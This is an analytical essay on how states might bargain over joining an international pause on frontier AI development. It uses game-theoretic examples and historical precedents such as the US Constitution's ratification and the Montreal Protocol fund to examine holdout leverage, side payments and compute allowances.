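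The subject of a demand doesn't show whether a government is trying to cover a real loss or gain an advantage. Farm purchases are unrelated to AI, but they could compensate a government for a real strategic loss that nobody can repair directly, much as reactor fuel helped to compensate Ukraine. A large compute reserve sounds like a security measure, but it could also give its owner a head start when the pause ends. One demand can easily serve both purposes, and the government making it may not have decided which matters more.

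The evidence that would distinguish a real security cost from a bluff is often secret. To prove how much it would lose by stopping, a state might have to reveal a hidden military programme, how far its laboratories have advanced, or how weak its defences are against a rival's AI. Disclosing any of these would help its rivals if the talks failed. A state with a real security cost may therefore refuse to explain its demand, as a bluffing state would.

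Chip controls show how far sincere observers can disagree. American officials say the controls protect national security, and Chinese officials say they suppress Chinese companies. Both descriptions could be accurate. If the United States were the last state to sign and insisted on keeping the controls during a pause, it might be guarding against a breakout, preserving a commercial lead, or both.

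The other signatories can learn about a state's motives by offering a substitute that addresses the same danger with less harm. If a state asks for a compute reserve in case a rival cheats, they could offer inspections of the rival's clusters, or a sealed reserve that neither side could use without the other knowing. Such offers should appeal to a state that mainly fears a rival's breakout, but not to one that wants a head start.

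Its answer is still imperfect evidence of sincerity, because a frightened government may refuse the substitute if it doesn't trust the inspectors. Suppose half of the states demanding a reserve are sincere, and that 70% of the sincere ones would accept the substitute but only 30% of the others would. A state that refuses then has a 30% chance of being sincere. If the first signatories treated every refusal as a bluff, they might lose a pause that proper compensation could have saved.

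## Spare signatories, staged starts and simultaneous signing

Suppose five states have signed, one more signature would activate the pause, and three states could supply it. Joining would cost them 10, 14 and 30. If the state with the lowest cost asks for 20, the five can instead offer 15 to the state whose cost is 14, which would accept. The lowest-cost state can therefore charge about 14 at most, a holdup rent of 4. If it were the only candidate and the pause were worth V = 90 to the five, the Nash formula with equal bargaining weights would give it 50, a rent of 40.

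| Candidates' costs | Signatures needed | Most the cheapest can charge | Its rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 10 and 30 | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| 10, 14 and 30 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| 10, 14 and 30 | 2 | 30 | 20 |

One spare signatory is enough to end a state's veto, but the state can still charge up to what signing would cost the spare. When the five need two signatures from three candidates, the most expensive candidate is the only replacement for either of the others, so each of the cheaper two can charge 30, the most expensive candidate's cost. Drafters would want several spares whose costs are close together.

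Competition can also reveal costs that governments would hide in ordinary bargaining. The five could ask for sealed bids, choose the lowest bidder and pay it the second-lowest bid. A state gains nothing by exaggerating, because its own bid never sets its payment and a higher bid might lose to another state's. The five would have to pay the promised amount even after learning that the winner would have accepted 10.

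These prices depend on the candidates not colluding. Three governments that agreed not to undercut one another could bargain as one, charge 50 and share a rent of 40. The prices also depend on the candidates being interchangeable. If a pause with the second-cheapest state were worth only 70 to the five, the cheapest could charge 34, which is its rival's cost plus the 20 that the five would lose by switching.

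### Nine states out of thirteen

The United States once replaced a unanimity rule with one that did not require every state's approval. Its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, needed the approval of all thirteen state legislatures, which took three and a half years, according to CSAC's *The Magical Number Nine and the Ratification of the Constitution* (2022). Maryland approved last, in 1781, after Virginia offered to give up its claims to land north-west of the Ohio River, as Maryland had long demanded.

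Amendments to the Articles of Confederation also needed every state's approval. In 1782 Rhode Island alone rejected a tariff that would have given Congress its own income to pay the war debt, as Kaminski, Schoenleber and colleagues (2013) recount in *The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution*.

The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 discussed ratification thresholds from seven states to thirteen. They rejected a threshold of ten by a vote of seven states to four, and only Maryland's delegation supported requiring all thirteen. They chose nine, and the Constitution would bind only the states that ratified it. In *The Federalist 43*, published in January 1788, James Madison wrote that requiring unanimity would have left the whole country exposed to the "caprice or corruption of a single member".

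The Articles of Confederation required unanimous consent for any change, and Madison admitted in *Federalist No. 40* that the delegates had departed from their instructions on this point. States facing a holdout can often do the same by writing a new agreement, provided it works without the holdout.

Rhode Island sent no delegates to the Constitutional Convention. In a referendum in March 1788 its voters rejected the Constitution by 2,714 to 238, though many supporters boycotted the vote. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify that June. Rhode Island's legislature still refused to call a ratifying convention, by 40 votes to 14 in October and 44 to 12 in December, according to EBSCO. By the end of 1789 every other state had joined.

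On 18 May 1790 the US Senate voted 13 to 8 to cut off Rhode Island's trade with the rest of the country. A Providence newspaper reported that the ban would start on 1 July and that Congress would demand $27,000 by 1 August, according to the editors' notes to *John Adams to William Ellery, 19 May 1790*. In the letter, Adams, then vice-president, suggested that if the inland towns still refused to ratify the Constitution, the seaports should ratify it alone and ask Congress for protection. On 24 May, citizens of Providence called a town meeting to decide how to keep trading with the United States if the state's convention rejected the Constitution. The convention ratified it five days later, by 34 votes to 32, according to Constituting America's *Rhode Island*. The House of Representatives had not yet passed the trade bill.

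Jabez Bowen, a Providence supporter of the Constitution, told Adams that the bill and the demand for money were the "procuring Causes" of ratification. His letter follows *William Smith to John Adams, 12 June 1790* in Adams's published papers. Another cause was that the state's ruling party had finished paying off the war debt in depreciated paper money, and it called a convention only then, in January 1790. But the convention adjourned in March without ratifying, and it ratified within two weeks after the Senate's vote.

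It also mattered whom the pressure hurt. George Benson, writing from Providence that May, complained that earlier trade restrictions had hurt only people who already wanted to join. He welcomed the Senate's bill because it would hurt the opponents too.

Rhode Island got very little for its delay. Governor Arthur Fenner's support depended on whether his ally Ebenezer Thompson kept his job as customs collector at Providence, which Adams thought would not be hard to arrange. Thompson got a different customs post. The state also proposed a long list of amendments, but Congress had already sent the Bill of Rights to the states. Maryland had won far more nine years earlier, when the other states could not go ahead without it.

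Larger states had more leverage, even under the nine-state rule. Virginia and New York had not yet ratified when New Hampshire did, and a union without them would have lacked the most populous state and been split into separate pieces. Both ratified within five weeks, by narrow votes, after supporters of the Constitution agreed to seek amendments.

### When nobody can replace the missing state

The United States and China are in Virginia's position rather than Rhode Island's. A threshold could let a pause start without either of them, but the other states might not want that pause.

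MIRI, the institute behind Scher and colleagues' proposal, sets out the objection that a single incautious project in a state outside a partial pause could wipe out the benefit of everyone else's restraint. The pause could even increase the danger, because careful developers would slow down while reckless ones took the lead. Researchers could move to the state outside, and its companies could undercut those that obeyed the rules. If this is right, every state that could host a frontier developer is irreplaceable, whatever the treaty's threshold.

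MIRI replies that a reckless developer also needs chips, which members of the agreement could withhold by controlling the few firms in the supply chain. The chips an outsider already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

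The reply is persuasive for small states, but it assumes that the United States and China have already joined. MIRI also thinks it is vital to include every country that holds very large numbers of advanced chips, and it expects better algorithms and hardware to make countries outside the agreement harder to contain over time. Controlling chip deliveries matters because data centres can be built quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months.

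Even a pause that some states don't join would buy time for safety research. Suppose, in an illustration based on Scher and colleagues' estimates, that a two-year pause with China is worth 90 to the other states, and a six-month pause without it is worth proportionally less, or about 22. If China would gain 10 from joining but 20 from staying out and catching up, the others would still have to pay it about 39 to join. They would pay 40 if no pause could start without China, so a legal right to start without it saves them almost nothing.

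A partial pause could also put pressure on states outside it, as the new American union did on Rhode Island. But Rhode Island was small and depended on trade with its neighbours. China can retaliate, so the trade pressure Salib proposes would meet much stronger resistance.

Most states can therefore be made replaceable. Brazil or Indonesia could stay out without ruining a pause, and so could the Gulf states while Washington controls their supply of chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands are harder to replace because no other country can do what TSMC and ASML do, but the other states can seek their help in a separate agreement that doesn't let either veto activation. The United States and China are irreplaceable in practice. A sensible rule might require both of them and any ten of twenty other willing states. This would leave the twenty with little leverage but would not reduce that of the United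 States or China.

### Starting in stages

Drafters can't replace the United States or China, but they can reduce how much depends on the last signature. For example, they could make duties grow with membership. The first few members might only have to report their large chip clusters. A limit on new clusters would apply once more states joined, and the halt would start at full membership.

Suppose V = 90 and three states remain, each indifferent to the pause. If no duties take effect until all three have signed, and the first signatories pay them one at a time, the first signatories keep only 11.25. Suppose instead that each new member activates another third of the duties, worth 30 to the first signatories. They lose 30 if any one state refuses, so each state can expect a payment of 15. The first signatories pay 45 in total and keep 45.

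Equal thirds are an optimistic assumption for an AI pause, however. If reporting and the limit on clusters are worth 10 each and the halt is worth 70, the state that can activate the halt can still demand 35, only 10 less than if the whole pause depended on it. Early members also need duties they can bear while others race. They could safely report their clusters, but stopping their training runs would remove the protection that a conditional pause is meant to provide.

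In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a staged path, which they present as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would start by issuing a joint declaration and tracking chips. Later they would notify each other before large training runs, then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them before the full agreement took effect. Moving between stages depends on growing trust rather than on the number of members. The stages could make a halt easier to accept, because each government would have seen the inspections work. But either country could still hold out at the last stage, which would provide most of the benefit, or stop at an earlier one that suited it.

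### Starting before the last ratification

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995.

Provisional application could greatly reduce a willing state's power to delay the pause. If the sixth state stops its laboratories while its parliament considers the treaty, the other five already have their pause and lose little by waiting for the final vote. But if the sixth state would lose 20 by pausing, its losses would begin immediately, so it would want compensation before agreeing to a provisional start.

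The five would weaken their bargaining position if they stopped first, so they should require the same essential states for the provisional start as for the treaty. The bargaining would then happen earlier but still have to happen, though in many countries a government can act provisionally before parliament votes. An American president, however, would probably need new legislation to make private laboratories stop.

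A state can also leave easily. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, Article 25 lets a government end provisional application by notifying the others that it doesn't intend to join. Russia did so in 2009 with the Energy Charter Treaty, which it had signed in 1994 and never ratified. A government could therefore start the pause without being paid and later demand payment to stay.

Stricter exit terms would weaken that threat. Scher and colleagues' draft would require a state withdrawing from the full agreement to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider obtained the chips it needed to catch up. Finke also expects governments to prefer an agreement they can leave if their view of AI changes. A harsh exit rule may therefore reduce holdup after the pause begins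 but make joining less attractive.

### Signing at the same time

On 3 September 2016, in Hangzhou, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama gave the UN secretary-general the documents by which China and the United States joined the Paris Agreement. The agreement then had 26 members, which accounted for 39% of the world's emissions, according to the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* (2016). The other 24 accounted for only about 1%.

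*In historic ceremony, UN chief hails China, US for formally joining Paris* (UN News, 2016) reported that the Paris Agreement still needed 29 more countries with 16% of emissions to take effect. The president of the UN General Assembly said China and the US had put "useful pressure" on the others. Enough countries joined within about a month.

The ceremony meant that neither leader had to join first and hope the other would follow. It wasn't quite simultaneous. *Xi Jinping, President Barack Obama of US and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon* (2016), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the two men handed over their documents "successively". Whoever went second could have refused, but only by humiliating himself in front of the cameras. An AI pause could avoid this small gap if a neutral official held both documents and neither took effect without the other.

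Paris was an easier case than a pause would be. Neither country was essential to meeting the agreement's threshold for taking effect, each set its own emissions target, and Obama joined without seeking Senate consent. The ceremony shows that two rivals can arrange to join at the same time, but it didn't test whether either would give up a chance to extract concessions.

In theory, having two irreplaceable states sign together would reduce delay more than it would reduce the payments to them. In the earlier waiting contest, the first of the two to sign received 25 out of a total gain of 100, and the second received 50. If both must sign together and neither is paid unless both sign, an equal split gives about 33 to each state and about 33 to the first signatories as a group. Neither state then gains by waiting to sign second, but the two still take two-thirds of the total. Either can also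 delay the signing by refusing to agree on a date.

Stopping the laboratories at the same time is harder than signing at the same time. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and be monitoring those above 1,000 by the tenth. Each country would have to trust the other about its smaller clusters for at least a few days, so inspectors would need to prepare well before the signing.

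### Sealed commitments

A neutral official could instead collect sealed commitments and open them all on the same day. Each government would list the partners it required, and the pause would begin if enough of the lists were compatible. Like secret signatures, this would make it harder for a smaller state to demand concessions in return for joining, but would do little to restrain the United States and China.

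The rules would have to specify what a government could write. If it could name a price, it might ask for too much. Suppose a state that would gain 10 from the pause can make only one demand, and thinks the most the others would pay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 90. Its best demand is 40, the same as in open bargaining, but this demand would fail 44% of the time. If governments could write only yes or no to fixed terms, none could demand a price in the envelope. But states that would lose from the pause would refuse unless the terms already compensated them.

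If the attempt failed and the official published the answers, the governments that had refused could begin bargaining immediately. To prevent this, the official might destroy the documents and announce only that the attempt had failed. Diplomats would probably still find out who had refused, and they would suspect the two irreplaceable states first.

### Would anyone believe a deadline?

A deadline limits holdup only if the last state thinks the others might really walk away. Suppose the sixth state would gain 10 from the pause and could expect a payment of 40 if talks continued. The other five offer 15 and say the offer expires on Friday. The state would gain 25 by accepting now, or 50 if the five later gave in and paid 40, so it will wait if it thinks they are more than 50% likely to give in. If they offer 30 instead, it will wait only if it puts that chance above 80%. A more generous offer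 therefore makes a doubtful deadline more effective, but the five have to pay more.

The test ban treaty's deadline passed without consequences. If the treaty was not in force three years after it opened for signature, the states that had ratified it could call a conference to discuss how to speed up ratification. They have met about every two years since 1999. By contrast, Rhode Island faced a trade ban that would start on a set date, and the senators had already shown they would vote for it.

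The five could make their deadline more believable by preparing an alternative to start on that date, such as a smaller pause with funding and inspectors in place. Their parliaments could also make their approval of the treaty expire at the deadline, so that reopening the treaty would require new votes. Both methods are weaker if the holdout is the United States or China, because the others would still need that country after the deadline.

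AI progress may set a real deadline for negotiators, because a pause can't prevent the creation of a dangerous model once a laboratory has finished training it. But nobody knows the date in advance, and a government that doubts the danger will also doubt that the deadline exists.

An expiry date on the pause itself creates a different problem. Finke warns that if a fixed term ended with a vote on renewal, developers could use the last months to prepare for a restart, and interest groups would gather to influence the vote. If renewal required every member's consent, each member would become irreplaceable again when the term ended. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this in 1995 because their treaty let a majority decide on its extension. A pause could go further and continue automatically unless a majority voted to end it.

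## Side payments that limit holdup and side payments that invite it

If the missing state is the United States or China, spare signatories can't replace it, and the other governments may have to choose between paying it and having no pause. With V = 90 and v = 10, five signatories that pay the last state 40 still keep 50. But other governments will notice, and any that expects to join a later stage of the pause, or a later agreement, then has a reason to sign last. A rule against all payments would remove that reason, but it would also keep out a state that would lose 20 by joining.

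The five can ease this dilemma by deciding in advance what they will pay for, when and to whom. Ideally, the rules would cover a state's losses without paying it more for joining late.

### Payments that fall due only on activation

In the sunk-payment sequence, the last of three irreplaceable states received 50 and the first only 12.5. The order can reverse if the payments agreed with the first signatories fall due only when the pause takes effect. Suppose again that V = 100, bargaining weights are equal and each state is indifferent to the pause itself. Call the promised payments t₁, t₂ and t₃, in order of signing.

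The last state's signature triggers the two earlier payments as well as the pause. It is therefore worth only 100 − t₁ − t₂ to the first signatories, and the last state gets half of that:

t₃ = (100 − t₁ − t₂)/2.

The first signatories keep the other half. When they bargain with the second state, both sides can foresee this. An extra unit promised to the second state costs the first signatories only half a unit, because it lowers the last state's payment by the other half. Nash's rule selects the payment that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, t₂ × (100 − t₁ − t₂)/2, which gives

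t₂ = (100 − t₁)/2.

The first signatories would then keep (100 − t₁)/4. They and the first state choose t₁ to maximise t₁ × (100 − t₁)/4, so t₁ = 50. Then t₂ = 25 and t₃ = 12.5.

This result assumes that the order of signing is fixed, that everyone knows V and can see earlier promises, and that nobody can change those promises later. It also assumes that each state considers how its own price will affect later states' prices. Miceli and Segerson find equal shares for cancellable land sales and for options to buy at an agreed price, but their result depends on working out each price with the others taken as given.

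| When the first signatories pay | First state | Second state | Last state | First signatories keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing, with no refund | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| On activation, with earlier promises fixed | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| On activation, taking other prices as given | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The second row fits talks in which each state signs a public, final contract before the next state starts to bargain. The third row is closer to talks in which every price stays negotiable until the end. The last state loses its advantage in both cases, but the first signatories save money only in the third.

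Paying on activation can also make possible a pause that sunk payments would prevent. In the earlier case, where three states would each lose 10 and the first signatories would gain 60, the first signatories would keep 3.75 under the second row's assumptions and 7.5 under the third's. Both gains are small but enough to make talks worth opening.

The last state might try to reopen the earlier promises. Under the second row, the first two states stand to lose 75 between them if the pause fails, so they might give up part of that to win the last signature. If the last state can bargain with those two states and the first signatories together, all 100 depends on its signature again and it can expect 50. To prevent this, the early states would have to be unable to accept less, perhaps because their legislatures had approved the exact sums.

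Payment on activation also carries a risk for early signers, which get nothing if the pause never starts. The first signatories could reduce this risk by paying any preparation costs when a state signs and the rest later. Because a single payment on the first day would give a state no financial reason to stay, they could also spread the later payments over the life of the pause and stop them if the state restarted its laboratories.

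### Contingent contracts in the laboratory

Collins and Isaac tested all-or-nothing contracts of this kind in land-assembly games. A buyer had twelve minutes to get the units they needed from four sellers, and participants could bargain by text message. With contingent contracts, no sale became final until the buyer had agreements for all four units. Without such contracts, the buyer risked paying for some units and failing to get the rest.

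Contingent contracts helped the parties reach agreements but didn't make buyers significantly better off. This resembles the first two rows of the table, where changing the timing leaves the first signatories with the same 12.5. The experiment didn't test whether early sellers earned more than late ones, so it is better evidence that contingent payments help close a deal than it is for the predicted reversal.

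The online appendix by Collins and Isaac (2012) suggests why buyers may have gained so little. Under contingent contracts, sellers sent one another more messages about a joint strategy, roughly eight more per group per period when buyers' and sellers' values were private. Most messages about joint strategy were about the order of selling, especially who would sell last. Collins and Isaac speculate that sellers cooperated more readily because these contracts let them split their earnings more equally. Several irreplaceable states could do the same by agreeing on a common price before any of them signed.

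### Five other payment rules

The table compares ordinary bargaining with five other rules, using equal bargaining weights and an illustrative gain to the paying states of V = 90. Each cell gives what the last state is paid, followed by the total the paying states spend.

| Rule | Last state gains 10 from the pause | Last state loses 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bargaining | 40 / 40 | 55 / 55 |
| Payment for measured cost only | 0 / 0 | 20 / 20 |
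| Two earlier signers receive the same payment | 10 / 30 | 25 / 75 |
| Early signers receive 20 on activation | 30 / 50 | 45 / 65 |
| Common fund with a firm limit of 30 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 |
| Penalty worth 30 for not signing | 25 / 25 | 40 / 40 |

A published cost formula eliminates the rent if the paying states stick to it and it measures costs correctly. Both conditions are hard to meet. An accountant can estimate the cost of idle data centres, but not the military value of staying in the race. If the formula recognised only 12 of the last state's 20 in losses, that state would refuse, and everyone would lose a pause with a joint gain of 70. A state could also build data centres to increase its claim, so the formula should ignore anything built after a set date. And the last state could bargain over the formula, by demanding a new category of cost that applies mainly to it.

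An equal-treatment clause extends any later concession to states that signed earlier. In the table, two states have already signed without payment, so every unit offered to the last state costs the paying states three. If m states must receive the same amount, counting the last one, the Nash payment is

t = aV/m − (1 − a)v.

The clause makes late concessions more expensive and removes the advantage of signing last, but it can cost a great deal when the last state needs real compensation. If that state would lose 40 by joining, the paying states would have to spend at least 120 on a pause worth 90 to them. They would refuse, even though a single payment of 65 to the last state would have left both sides better off.

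The clause adds little to the cost if the early signers are also the states that pay, because they would just pay one another. Where it does raise the cost, early signers gain whenever the last state gets more, so they may quietly encourage its demands. The clause also wouldn't cover a separate deal made outside the treaty.

A reward for early signing changes the last state's price only if the reward is due when the pause takes effect. In the table, promising 20 to early signers makes the last signature worth less to the paying states, which lowers the last state's payment by 10. The paying states still spend 10 more in total, so the reward is worthwhile only if it also brings signatures forward or makes a pause more likely. A state that has a 50% chance of being last and receiving 40, and would otherwise receive nothing, would sign early for a little over 20. A state certain of being last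 would want more than 40. Early rewards therefore work best on states that are unsure how important they will be, but these states seldom have the most leverage.

A common fund lets the paying states agree on their contributions and negotiate as one. This makes it harder for the last state to collect twice for the same loss or to play one contributor against another. A budget limit also holds down the price, as long as nobody believes the contributors would add more. But a large fund lets every candidate see how much money is available, and the contributors may argue over who should pay.

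If the fund can give the money to a substitute, it can more easily refuse an excessive demand. In Winn and McCarter's experiments, having a less valuable alternative plot of land available reduced delay by 35.7% and almost eliminated failed deals.

Like the trade pressure Salib proposes, penalties for staying out reduce the payment the last state can demand, though retaliation can cancel the saving. The penalties have to apply before the pause takes effect, because an irreplaceable state can avoid any later penalty by not signing, which keeps the pause from taking effect at all.

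### How one state's offer affects the others

An offer to one government changes what the others gain by joining or staying out, which the table omits because it treats the last state's price as a matter between two sides. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) analyses this problem for one party that makes offers to many others. When people outside the deal benefit from it, that party tends to sign up too few. In a pause, each new member makes staying out more attractive, so the first signatories must offer more to bring in any of the remaining states. They may then settle for a pause with fewer members than would be best for all the states together.

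Segal shows that making an offer conditional on unanimous acceptance solves this problem, for the same reason that requiring everyone to sign up ended free riding in Tabarrok's flood example. The party making the offers then chooses the best outcome for everyone combined, while keeping each participant's payment as low as possible. But like the theory of assurance contracts, the model rules out counter-offers and so leaves out holdup.

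Unanimity is also fragile in large groups. Segal gives the example of an acceptance lost in the mail. Suppose twenty states want to join, but each has a 5% chance of failing to ratify for some unrelated reason. All twenty would succeed only about 36% of the time. Segal finds that with many participants and small risks of this kind, individual participants stop being pivotal and the inefficiency returns.

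*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes a cheaper way to win agreement when a majority is enough. A developer wants to buy a green area from three neighbours, each of whom would be worse off from the sale. Two votes will approve it. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive. Each neighbour is better off voting yes whatever the others do. All three therefore vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays only three pennies.

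This method could work on states that a pause would hurt whether or not they joined. Taiwan, for example, would lose chip sales if its customers stopped building frontier models. The method wouldn't work on a state whose loss comes from halting its own laboratories, because that state can avoid the loss by staying outside. It also doesn't work under unanimity, where every vote is decisive. Dal Bó also finds that voters can protect themselves by acting together. Governments that realised how little they had received for a large loss would probably try to leave.

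In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000), the participants make the offers themselves, and the result can be worse than with no payments. In one example, two states can each halt or race. If both halt, each gets 2. If both race, each gets 0. If only one halts, it gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for halting, neither gains by racing, and both can halt.

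But either state can do better by changing its promise. While the second state still offers 2, the first could promise slightly more than 1 for each halt, including its own. Halting would then be expensive for the first state, so the promise would commit it to racing. The second would still halt, because the payment just covers its loss. The first state would get nearly 3 and the second almost nothing, and their combined gain would fall from 4 to 3.

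Jackson and Wilkie find that good outcomes are much easier to support with three or more participants. A state can promise to pay several others large sums if it breaks its word, and no single recipient can afford to cancel all those promises. Two states can get a similar effect by giving deposits to a neutral third party, so the United States and China could benefit from an escrow agent even if no other state's signature mattered. The protection weakens if all the other participants can act together to cancel the promises.

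The more recent *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) lets players add binding promises in small steps, with a limit on each step. Everyone must agree before the next round begins. In one example, cooperation would give the first player 10 and the second −3. In each of six rounds, the first player promises to pay the second 1 more if both cooperate. They then cooperate and end up with 4 and 3.

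The small steps matter because each promise is too small to change the game much. After each round, the players could still stop and return to their original outcome of zero, and that possibility gives both a reason to follow the plan. Geffner and colleagues prove that such a process can support any outcome that maximizes total gain, as long as every player does better than in the original equilibrium and that equilibrium isn't one of a few special cases.

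The same process could also leave the first player with 1 and the second with 6. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as equal division, if the players can't agree on a split. In a pause, the last state would have to accept the default before it used its leverage. Small steps protect the parties from manipulative promises, but they don't settle how much the last state should be paid to sign.

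### The ozone fund of 1990

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty to combine payments for joining with penalties for staying out. It took effect in 1989 without China or India. By June 1990 its 60 parties accounted for over 90% of the production and consumption of these chemicals, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Neither country could stop the treaty from operating, but both had large populations that would soon want refrigerators, and their future use of the chemicals could undo much of the treaty's benefit.

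At that meeting, in London, the parties created a fund to help developing countries comply. UNEP's *Annex IV* sets contributions of $53.3 million a year for 1991 to 1993, which adds up to the usual figure of $160 million. The United States was to pay a quarter. Governments planned to raise the budget to $240 million if China and India joined. Britain likewise offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

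In June 1991 the parties raised the fund to $200 million at the meeting where China announced that it would join (Hansard 1991). India joined in 1992, and the three-year budget reached $240 million. The additional money therefore depended on participation, although the fund paid for approved projects and didn't give either government cash for signing.

### Did China and India collect holdup rent?

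Both countries held back until richer countries offered money and technology, so their conduct resembled holdup. But the fund's terms point mainly to compensation. UNEP's *Decision II/8* limited the fund to "agreed incremental costs", meaning the additional costs of complying with the protocol. These included converting factories, buying patents, retraining workers and retiring equipment early. Assessors had to look for the cheapest effective option, avoid counting costs twice and account for any savings.

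The sums were also small. A $40 million increase for China came to less than four cents per person over three years. American officials had estimated the protocol's benefits to the United States alone in the trillions of dollars, so an even split of the joint gain would have meant far larger payments. China and India probably gained something beyond their costs, through generous cost estimates or influence over the rules, but nothing in the budget suggests that they received much of the value of their participation.

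The fund gave the same terms to developing countries that had already joined. Mexico, Egypt and Nigeria, which were parties before the London meeting, paid nothing into the fund and could apply for its money, so they lost little by signing before China. The fund's committee had seven members from the recipient countries and seven from the others. If it couldn't reach consensus, a decision needed a two-thirds majority that included a majority of each group, so neither group could rewrite the cost rules alone.

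The formula still created awkward boundaries. One developing country outside the protocol complained that its consumption per person put it between the treaty's two categories. Singapore had to contribute about $69,000 a year, while Malaysia paid nothing. The rules also had to discourage countries from building factories just to be paid for converting them, and the committee later refused to fund the conversion of capacity installed after 25 July 1995. A formula for AI data centres would need a similar cutoff date, preferably one before negotiations began.

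Contributors worried about setting an expensive precedent. At the London meeting, a major potential contributor, almost certainly the United States, insisted that the fund shouldn't be a model for other negotiations. The final decision also left future environmental arrangements open. Two years later, the UN climate convention nonetheless promised developing countries help with their "agreed full incremental costs", so the disclaimer evidently hadn't stopped governments from learning what others had been willing to pay.

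The fund has continued well past its first three years, and TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) assesses how much the fund will need for 2027 to 2029. Regular replenishment lets contributors pay as countries carry out their commitments, but it also gives recipients repeated chances to ask for more. An AI pause that relied on three-year budgets would face the same repeated bargaining, with the added danger that a dissatisfied state might restart its laboratories.

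### Trade restrictions on non-parties

The protocol combined payments with restrictions on trade with non-parties. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from these countries starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could be exempt if it showed that it was complying anyway, so the restrictions depended more on whether a country complied than on whether it had joined.

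These measures reduced the payment a country needed to join by making it less attractive to stay out. If a country would lose 20 by complying and 15 from trade restrictions by staying out, it would need a payment of only 5 to join. The restrictions also hurt outsiders more as membership grew, because fewer countries remained to trade with. Large home markets and domestic production of the chemicals gave China and India some protection.

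The effect of the restrictions is hard to separate from that of the fund. Seventeen countries joined in the year after the London meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, but they faced both at once, along with growing evidence of damage to the ozone layer. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the rules on technology transfer, but rejects the treaty as a general model.

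An AI pause would differ from the Montreal Protocol in two ways. The Protocol was already in force, so its members could penalise China and India under the treaty. A pause that needs China's signature would give its members no such powers until China signs. The fund could also help a factory switch to a substitute chemical and keep making refrigerators, whereas a laboratory that stops frontier development has no equivalent substitute. The remaining loss would be strategic, and a list of engineering costs would leave out most of it.

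### When the payment is compute

Unlike cash, a compute allowance automatically begins when the pause takes effect, because a state needs permission to train above the limit only once the limit applies. The first signatories therefore don't risk giving the allowance away and then having no pause, as they would if they delivered chips early.

An allowance promised to an early signer also lowers the payment the last state can demand, but partly by making the pause worse. If 10 units of allowance make the pause worth 20 less to the first signatories, the last signature is worth 70 to them instead of 90. At v = 10, the payment falls from 40 to 30. The first signatories lose 20 to save 10, and they may also damage the pause in ways that money can't repair.

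Cost formulas work poorly for allowances because market prices don't measure danger. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, using 10,000 of them for a year would cost about $175 million. That much computing would permit far more training than the draft treaty's limit, and other governments might pay much more than $175 million to prevent that training. A formula could more safely cover the computing a country needs to run existing models, based on its past use and subject to inspection.

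An equal-treatment clause would extend any allowance given to one state to all the others, which can discourage a state from asking for one. Suppose there are six states, and each unit of allowance is worth 1 to the state that receives it and reduces the other five's combined payoff by 2, shared equally. If all six receive one unit, each gains 1 from its own allowance and loses 2 from the others'. The state that asked is then worse off than if it hadn't, unless it can use the allowance more effectively than the rest.

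The clause depends on allowances being public, because secret ones can spread. Segal describes a manufacturer that sells to two competing shops. The three firms' combined profit is largest if each shop buys a quarter of the amount that would drive the price to zero. But once the first shop has bought its quarter, the manufacturer and the second shop gain by secretly agreeing on three-eighths, since the first shop bears part of the loss from the lower price. The sponsor of a pause could similarly grant one state a private exemption at the expense of another that had already signed. A public register of allowances would make this harder.

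Escrow is difficult too, because chips stored in a neutral country until activation would lose value as newer ones appeared, and the host could demand something for releasing them. Remote access would be easier to control. A common fund could rent computing time in monitored data centres for medicine or public services and supply it month by month, which would apply the idea of small steps to a payment in kind. Decision II/8 is a partial precedent because it allowed some contributions in goods or services instead of cash.

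If a state left the pause, the operator could switch off its monitored access to existing models, but couldn't take back a model the state had secretly trained and copied. The first signatories would therefore do better to offer money where they can, then monitored access, and to leave out training allowances even when the last state says it would accept nothing else. If the state means this, withholding the allowances will prevent the pause from taking effect.
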